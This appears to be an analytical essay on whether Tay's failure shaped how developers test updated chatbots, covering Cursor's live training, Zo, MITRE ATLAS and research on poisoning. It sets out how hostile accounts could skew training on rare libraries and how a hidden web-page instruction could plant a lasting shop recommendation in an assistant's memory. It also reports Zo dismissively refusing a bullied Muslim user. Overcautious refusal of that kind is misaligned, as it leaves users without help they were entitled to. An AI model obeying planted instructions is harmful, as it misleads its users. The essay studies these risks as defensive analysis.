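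Large batches protect common behaviour much better than rare behaviour. At 400 million requests a day, Tab handles about 33 million in two hours. If 200 hostile accounts made 500 requests each in that time, they would contribute only 0.3% of the total. But if ordinary users made 1,000 requests involving an obscure library, twenty hostile accounts making 50 each could supply half the data about it. These figures only illustrate the difference, because not every request becomes a training example and Cursor may limit how much one account can contribute. CursorBench would be unlikely to detect the resulting change in behaviour unless Cursor's own engineers happened to use that library.

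The short update cycle gives an attacker some of the quick feedback that Tay's trolls had, because the attacker can try a new checkpoint several times a day and adjust their method. A successful attack could also do more damage than an offensive tweet, because people recognise a racist remark immediately, while insecure code can run for months before anybody notices.

There don't appear to be any public reports of users poisoning Tab or Composer. This is only mildly reassuring, because one bad package recommendation looks like an ordinary mistake, and outsiders don't have the logs that would reveal a pattern. Neither of the company's posts on live training mentions a defence against hostile users.

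### Independent checks and other developers

No outsider seems to have measured how much the live updates improve Cursor's models. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an attempt to reproduce the Tab method with a model with 1.5 billion weights. The model's average score on code completion rose from 4.5 to 6.9 out of 10, above the score of a 32-billion-weight model from the same family. But the team didn't have enough real users, so another AI model scored the completions. The experiment shows that a small model can learn to satisfy a consistent judge, which is easier than learning from programmers who accept suggestions for many different reasons.

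The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis tested Composer 2.5 as a finished product. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, the model took an average of 6.7 minutes per task and, in its fast mode, cost an average of $0.44, compared with $4.14 for one of the most expensive Claude set-ups. These results provide little evidence about live training because they don't compare the model before and after a series of updates. That comparison would require running the same tasks on saved checkpoints from different days, which only Cursor has.

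Other companies learn from developers' behaviour without claiming the same speed. Augment Code announced in 2024 that it had trained its completion model on the way programmers naturally work, but a company can use a method like this whether it releases updates hourly or only occasionally. Trajectory sells other businesses a system for training models on real interactions and deploying them, but Karanam didn't say in his talk how often its customers update their models.

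Shopify comes closest to Cursor's pace. One of its agents answers shop owners' questions about their stores, such as which products are nearly out of stock, and handles up to 2,000 requests a minute. Every day, software searches anonymised conversations for those an AI judge has scored poorly. Several other models criticise each failure and agree on a hint, and the system replays the conversation with the hint added. If the judge approves the new version, it becomes training material. If not, it goes to human experts. Shopify then retrains the model daily on the old and new examples.

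A hostile shop owner would have less direct influence over Shopify's system than a hostile Cursor user has over Composer. The owner's conversation may get into the training data, but the reward comes from a judge that Shopify has adjusted to agree with human experts. However, the judge can miss the same problems the experts miss, whereas Cursor's users might expose them. Shopify says that it retrains daily but not that it deploys each day's model, so it may not update the deployed weights within a day.

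Cursor appears to be the only developer that has publicly described updating a deployed language model's weights several times a day based on users' behaviour. In September 2026, Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* still treated routine weight updates as the harder step. Companies were more readily adopting systems that save memories or revise instructions, because people can inspect and reverse those changes. The article suggested that weight updates would catch on first in valuable, high-volume work with clear feedback. Code completion fits that description well, because a user either accepts a suggestion by pressing Tab or doesn't.

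It isn't clear whether Cursor's models still learn this way. Cursor (2026) announced on 14 August that SpaceX, which also owns the maker of Grok, had completed its purchase of the company. On 30 November the editor became Grok Build, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). Neither announcement mentioned the live training of Tab or Composer.

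## Whether developers check updates because of Tay

Cursor and OpenAI test updated models before releasing them, and some press accounts credit Tay with making companies more careful. ITPro's *Can Microsoft's new approach to AI erase the memory of Tay?* says the disaster "inspired a new way of thinking at Microsoft". *Microsoft is upstaging Google in A.I. now* (Mollman, 2023) argues that the disaster helped the company get ahead of Google.

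If developers check updates because of Tay, some of them should say so, and their practice should have changed after March 2016. Their checks should also be able to catch what went wrong with Tay.

Tay failed on its first day, so it isn't an example of a bad update, and nobody outside Microsoft knows exactly what went wrong. If users dictated most of the offensive tweets, testers could have prevented them by trying "repeat after me" before the launch. If Tay saved hostile users' replies and sent them to strangers, no earlier test could have found those replies, because nobody had written them yet. In that case, Microsoft would have needed to check users' messages before Tay reused them.

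Microsoft had also tested Tay before launching it, according to Lee's apology, so the practice predates Tay's failure. At most, the failure changed what developers test for, or led them not to let a chatbot learn between releases.

### What Microsoft's executives said

The most direct statement came from Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, at the London launch of his book *Hit Refresh*. In *Tay scandal taught us to take accountability, says Microsoft CEO*, Shepherd quotes him as saying that the episode was one of the things that "has really influenced our design principles". Nadella said that Microsoft had to be able to foresee such attacks and was working on how to test an AI and make sure that it didn't lose control. He didn't describe a particular test or mention updates.

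According to Wikipedia's article on Tay, Diana Kelley, then a senior cybersecurity executive at Microsoft, said in 2019 that learning from the chatbot had been important in expanding the AI team's knowledge. Her remark doesn't show what the team did differently.

In February 2023, three days after the company added OpenAI's technology to its Bing search engine, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told the podcast *Hard Fork* that Tay was "one of the catalyzing events" that made Microsoft take AI safety and ethics seriously. Mollman reports that, in Scott's view, this work reduced internal resistance to OpenAI's technology because staff already knew how they would prepare it for launch, which would mean that Tay helped Microsoft release a chatbot sooner.

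The preparation was incomplete. Within about a week, the new Bing told one of the podcast's hosts during a long conversation that it loved them, and Microsoft limited how many messages people could exchange with it. There is no sign that other users had taught Bing to do this.

All three executives had a reason to present an embarrassing failure as a useful lesson. But Scott gained little by reminding people of Tay seven years later, so it is reasonable to believe that the episode affected how Microsoft's leaders thought about AI. Their remarks offer very little evidence about whether it changed how the company tested updates.

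### Zo, Tay's successor

Microsoft's next English-language chatbot, Zo, is better evidence, because outsiders could see some of the company's changes. In October 2016 David Forstrom, who directed Microsoft's work on conversational computing, told VentureBeat that Tay had been "a learning experience" and that the company wouldn't back down. Users noticed Zo on the messaging app Kik that December.

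Zo avoided controversy from the start. It wouldn't discuss abortion, and it treated the number of elected representatives in Congress as too political to mention. When VentureBeat's reporter asked three questions about the alt-right, Nazis and the Third Reich, Zo protested each time and then said "Bye!"

In *Microsoft's 'Zo' Chatbot Picked Up Some Offensive Habits*, Shah says Microsoft also limited Zo to Kik at first because of Tay. An offensive reply on Kik normally reaches only the people in that conversation, whereas strangers could read Tay's tweets. But Microsoft was already planning to bring Zo to Skype and Facebook Messenger, and by 2018 Zo was on Twitter too.

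The topic filters could make Zo's replies cruel to ordinary users. In Quartz's *Microsoft’s politically correct chatbot is even worse than its racist one*, a journalist who had talked to Zo for over a year says she told it, "I get bullied sometimes for being Muslim". Zo answered that it had no interest in chatting about religion. When she wrote only "I get bullied sometimes", it sympathised and asked what had happened. Zo also replied dismissively to a mention of a bar mitzvah, but chatted cheerfully about going to church.

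The filters also failed to stop Zo from calling the Quran "very violent" in its fourth message to a BuzzFeed News reporter. The reporter had asked about healthcare, so a filter on the reporter's message would have had nothing to catch, and Microsoft needed an effective check on Zo's reply as well. Zo also gave an opinion on Osama bin Laden's capture in response to a message containing only his name. Microsoft had apparently not included even this notorious name in its list of forbidden subjects.

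Refusing to discuss a subject is a sensible precaution if a company doesn't know, or won't say, how its last chatbot went wrong. It limits what trolls can get a chatbot to say, whether they dictate its words, provoke it or teach it. But it isn't a check on updates. Microsoft had already given Tay canned answers for a few subjects, and it applied the same method to many more with Zo.

Microsoft still let a chatbot learn from users after Tay. When it announced Zo in December 2016, it said that the chatbot "learns from human interactions", with "strong checks and balances" to protect it from exploitation. A spokesperson told Quartz in 2018 that Zo still learned from its conversations and that the team rolled out new capabilities "methodologically".

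This may mean that Microsoft's staff reviewed what Zo had learned before it could use it. If Tay had no such review, this would be the change that the popular history predicts. But Microsoft has never explained how Tay learned, so we can't compare the two. BuzzFeed News reports that the chatbots had the same technological backbone, though Microsoft called Zo's technology more evolved. Xuedong Huang, a senior AI researcher at Microsoft, said only that the company was doing "a much better job" with Zo (Wheelwright, 2017, *One year after Tay, Microsoft is still big on bots*).

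We can't tell from Zo's record how good the new safeguards were, because a chatbot with weak defences may survive if nobody attacks it. Microsoft told BuzzFeed News in 2017 that it had seen no coordinated attempt to corrupt Zo. Microsoft shut Zo down in stages during 2019.

### Guidelines that leave Tay out

In November 2018 Microsoft published ten guidelines for companies that build chatbots. Microsoft's *Responsible bots* (2018) says they are meant to help developers design a bot that earns people's trust. Cheng (2018), in *Microsoft introduces guidelines for developing responsible conversational AI*, traces them to the company's experience since 1995, including its more recent work on Zo and the assistant Cortana. DevClass noted with some amusement that she doesn't mention Tay.

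Some of the advice would have helped Tay. Under the guidelines, developers should limit the topics a bot can discuss, so that one built to take pizza orders doesn't discuss race or religion, and use software that detects offensive messages and responds suitably. Microsoft had done both with Zo, so Tay probably influenced the guidelines at least indirectly. The launch announcement doesn't mention Tay, but any public relations department would advise leaving out such a well-known failure.

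Cheng gave other reasons for caution. She was particularly concerned about bots that help people with employment, money or health, where bad advice can do serious harm without offending anyone. She also recommended a tool for tracing the cause of errors, which a bank would want for its chatbot even if trolls had never targeted it.

Microsoft's developer training unit *Design your bot so that it respects relevant cultural norms* comes closer to describing Tay, though it doesn't name it. It warns of "myriad, malicious, anonymous actors" and assumes that people will exploit any system they can. It recommends filtering both sides of the conversation and says moderation should never be left entirely to bots.

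The same unit suggests that a bot should learn from users' reports of abuse. Trolls could exploit this too by reporting harmless replies in large numbers, just as the trolls in Meta's SafetyMix experiments supplied wrong labels. So even Microsoft's cautious advice allows bots to learn from the public, and it leaves developers to work out which users to believe.

### The security profession's version of Tay

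Security specialists mention Tay more readily. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems that lists Tay as case AML.CS0009. PromptRiskDB, a website that reproduces the catalogue's cases, presents Tay as an example of poisoned training data.

In ATLAS's version, users skewed Tay's dataset by repeating racist language to it with the "repeat after me" command, and Tay then used that language without prompting in conversations with innocent people. Russell Thomas made much the same claim in 2016 but withdrew it when he couldn't find any later use of the dictated text. ATLAS therefore presents as fact the part of the story with the weakest public evidence.

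This matters to developers who use the case to plan a defence. If dictated text corrupted Tay's training data, the answer is to filter what the chatbot learns from. If Tay only posted the text, that filter would have done nothing, and a company that followed the lesson in ATLAS could still launch a chatbot that repeats slurs on request. In that case, Microsoft should have removed the command or checked the tweets before posting them.

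There is some evidence that the story of Tay influenced what companies worried about. For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed 28 organisations about attacks on machine learning. When asked which attack would affect them most, more organisations chose poisoning than any other, and one financial technology company gave Tay as an example of what it feared. But 25 of the 28 said they lacked the right tools to secure their systems, so four years after Tay, companies could fear poisoning without having done much about it. Interviewees may also have been more likely to mention Tay because the interviewers worked at Microsoft.

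Tay has remained a standard example since then. ISACA's *Subverting AI's Intellect*, written for people who audit and secure computer systems, used it in 2024 to show that data poisoning happens outside the laboratory. In a July memorandum, INSS (2026), an Israeli institute for national security studies, put Tay first among four representative cases of real-world poisoning. Another of the four is a study on doses of warfarin, a blood-thinning drug, in which the researchers poisoned the data themselves.

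Tay may be well known partly because so few cases are public. Companies rarely announce that someone has poisoned their training data, and they may not know when it happens. Instructors who want a memorable example have few alternatives to Tay, whether or not it fits the definition of data poisoning.

A security team that works through ATLAS will still ask whether outsiders can influence its training data. This is probably the most plausible way for Tay to affect a company that has no interest in chatbots from 2016. But only records from such a team could show that Tay prompted a check that the rest of the catalogue would not have.

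### What dialogue researchers took from it

The clearest link between Tay and a defence against hostile users is at Meta. Ju and colleagues, who developed methods for finding trolls' feedback, cited Lee's apology in their paper. Meta then removed some of the suspicious data before retraining BlenderBot 3 in batches. Meta's researchers therefore had Tay in mind, at least as an example, when they worked on learning from the public. But researchers often open a paper with a famous failure, and the trolls who visited BlenderBot 3 would have given Meta the same reason to filter even without Tay.

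*Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (2021), by Dinan and colleagues, named a type of failure after Tay. In the "Tay effect", a chatbot produces harmful content itself, rather than agreeing with a user's harmful remark or giving dangerous advice in an emergency. The paper also provided automated tests that developers could run on a model before releasing it.

This is good evidence that Tay helped shape pre-release testing, but the researchers drew a different lesson from Tay than the popular one. Their definition covers a chatbot that has learned nothing from its users, so a developer can test for the effect in a frozen model. Tay had become a name for offensive output in general.

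Other researchers continued to let chatbots learn from conversations. *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (2019) describes a chatbot that estimated how well each conversation was going. When the user seemed satisfied, it saved the user's replies as examples to imitate. When it detected a likely mistake, it asked for feedback. The developers periodically retrained it on everything it had collected. People feared that Tay had imitated its users too. The main safeguard in this chatbot was the satisfaction estimate, which might easily fail to screen out a troll who was enjoying himself.

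The aim was to improve the chatbot without paying people to write more training examples. Retraining periodically lets developers check each new version, but it is also a convenient way to train a model.

Seering et al. (2020) disagreed with critics who blamed Tay's failure on unrestrained machine learning. They thought chatbots that take their vocabulary from users had failed mainly because of a flawed design premise, not poor technology. They tested their own learning chatbot as a member of an established online community, where people know one another and have to live with whatever they teach it. This was hardly true of the 4chan users who wrote to Tay. If they are right, who teaches a chatbot matters at least as much as checking what it has learned.

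Developers outside Microsoft have also had to respond publicly to comparisons with Tay. When Lee Luda was compared to Tay, ScatterLab's chief executive stressed that Luda's learning was delayed, so by then a company could evidently offer delay as reassurance. But he said this after the controversy had begun, so it doesn't show why ScatterLab had designed Luda that way.

The check that best fits the popular account of Tay comes from Pandorabots, which provides software for building chatbots. Its bots can remember details within one conversation, but a human supervisor has to approve anything a user teaches them before they keep it for all users. Its chief executive, Lauren Kunze, told Quartz that these safeguards had defeated several organised attempts by 4chan users to corrupt Mitsuku, its best-known chatbot. Quartz doesn't say when Pandorabots introduced the approval rule. If it was before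 March 2016, Tay can't be the reason for it, and Microsoft could have copied a working solution.

### Reasons that have nothing to do with Tay

Even a developer who had never heard of Tay would have good reasons to update a model in batches and test each one.

Cost is one reason to update a model occasionally rather than after every message. At two bytes per weight, a model the size of BlenderBot 3 takes up about 350 gigabytes. If it learned separately from each of 1,000 users, the developer would have to store 350,000 gigabytes of weights. Training a small set of extra weights for each user is much cheaper, but most services give everyone the same model. The developer then has to copy each update to every machine that runs the model, which is easier to do occasionally.

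Developers also can't learn much from a single message about how the model should change, so even Cursor collects a large batch first. Once a developer has a batch and a finished checkpoint, testing it before release takes relatively little extra work.

Developers also test because a model can lose old skills when it learns new ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Suppose an update raises accuracy by 10 percentage points on 5% of questions and lowers it by one point on all the others. Overall accuracy falls by nearly half a point (0.05 × 10 − 0.95 × 1 = −0.45), but a test of only the new skill would show a 10-point gain. The developer has to retest the old skills to detect the loss, and would have to do so even if every user behaved well.

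Privacy law gives companies another reason to wait, because they need time to check that they may use a conversation and to remove personal details from it. ScatterLab's fine showed the risk of breaking privacy law much more clearly than Tay did, at least to Korean companies.

Programmers have long tested whether a new version of their software breaks what worked before, and Cursor's search for regressions continues that practice. For Composer, a racist outburst would be a minor risk compared with a bug that deletes files, so Cursor would have reason to check updates before release even if Tay had never happened.

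The largest developers also test whether a new model has dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. These tests would be necessary even if the model had never learned from a conversation, because the danger comes from what it can do for a malicious user. They can also draw attention away from faults that ordinary users encounter, such as GPT-4o's flattery.

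None of this rules out Tay as one of several causes. A company's release policy that doesn't mention Tay wouldn't settle the question either. Many developers publish a system card with a new model to describe the tests and their results, but they have no particular reason to record which past scandal prompted a test.

The press claim is therefore fair for Microsoft's leaders and for the topics Zo refused to discuss, but much weaker for chatbots in general. Tay gave researchers and security staff a memorable example, but developers need to retest a changed model because of how models are trained, and that need would have arisen without Tay once companies started updating large models regularly. Tay is more likely to have affected which problems developers test for than whether they test at all. Showing a larger effect would require an engineer or an internal document that credits Tay with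 a particular release check.

### What a test of the weights misses

Even if a developer tests every new checkpoint thoroughly, one user's words can still affect another user's answers. MITRE now lists this separately from poisoned training data, as *AI Agent Context Poisoning*, in which an attacker manipulates a language model's context to change its behaviour persistently. The attacker can get the model to save an instruction or preference in its memory, or place one in a conversation that the model will read again later.

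Suppose an assistant reads a web page for a user, and the page contains a hidden instruction to remember that a certain shop is the most reliable place to buy electronics. If the assistant saves this as a note, it may recommend the shop for months. The user never asked for the note and may not know it exists. Rerunning the release tests with an empty memory would give the same good results, because the weights haven't changed.

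A trial with real users might not reveal the problem either. If 5,000 of 10 million users have the planted note, a random trial of 10,000 people will include about five of them. Their bad recommendations would barely change the average, and each would look like a matter of taste.

A note that a user writes for herself is different, because an assistant that is rude to her at her own request has not been corrupted. Notes become a problem when someone else's text creates them, or when several people share the assistant's memory, as a company's staff might. One employee could then change what the assistant tells all the others, much as one pupil could change what SimSimi said to a whole school.

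Retrieved posts can have a similar effect without being saved, as they did with Grok in July 2025 if xAI's account is right. One of the four cases INSS describes is a state-level example, the Pravda network of pro-Russian websites. A developer may collect propaganda from such sites as training data, in which case tests before release may catch the effect. A chatbot may also find a page in a live search and repeat it within seconds of publication, long after the model passed those tests.

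Testers can cover some of this by planting bad notes and posts and checking how the whole system responds. If they ask the chatbot 1,000 questions with its memory empty before a release, they could ask them again with each of 20 planted notes. Software could generate and grade the resulting 21,000 answers. But an attacker can write a note after the release that the testers didn't try, so the developer also needs controls that work while people are using the chatbot, such as checking finished replies, recording where each note came from, and letting users see and delete their notes.

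Pandorabots' rule could protect a memory that many people share if users teach the bot slowly enough for a supervisor to keep up. It won't work for a chatbot that searches millions of new posts a day. Companies that prefer saved memories to weight updates because people can inspect the memories still need someone to inspect them. A release gate for new weights doesn't make anyone responsible for that.
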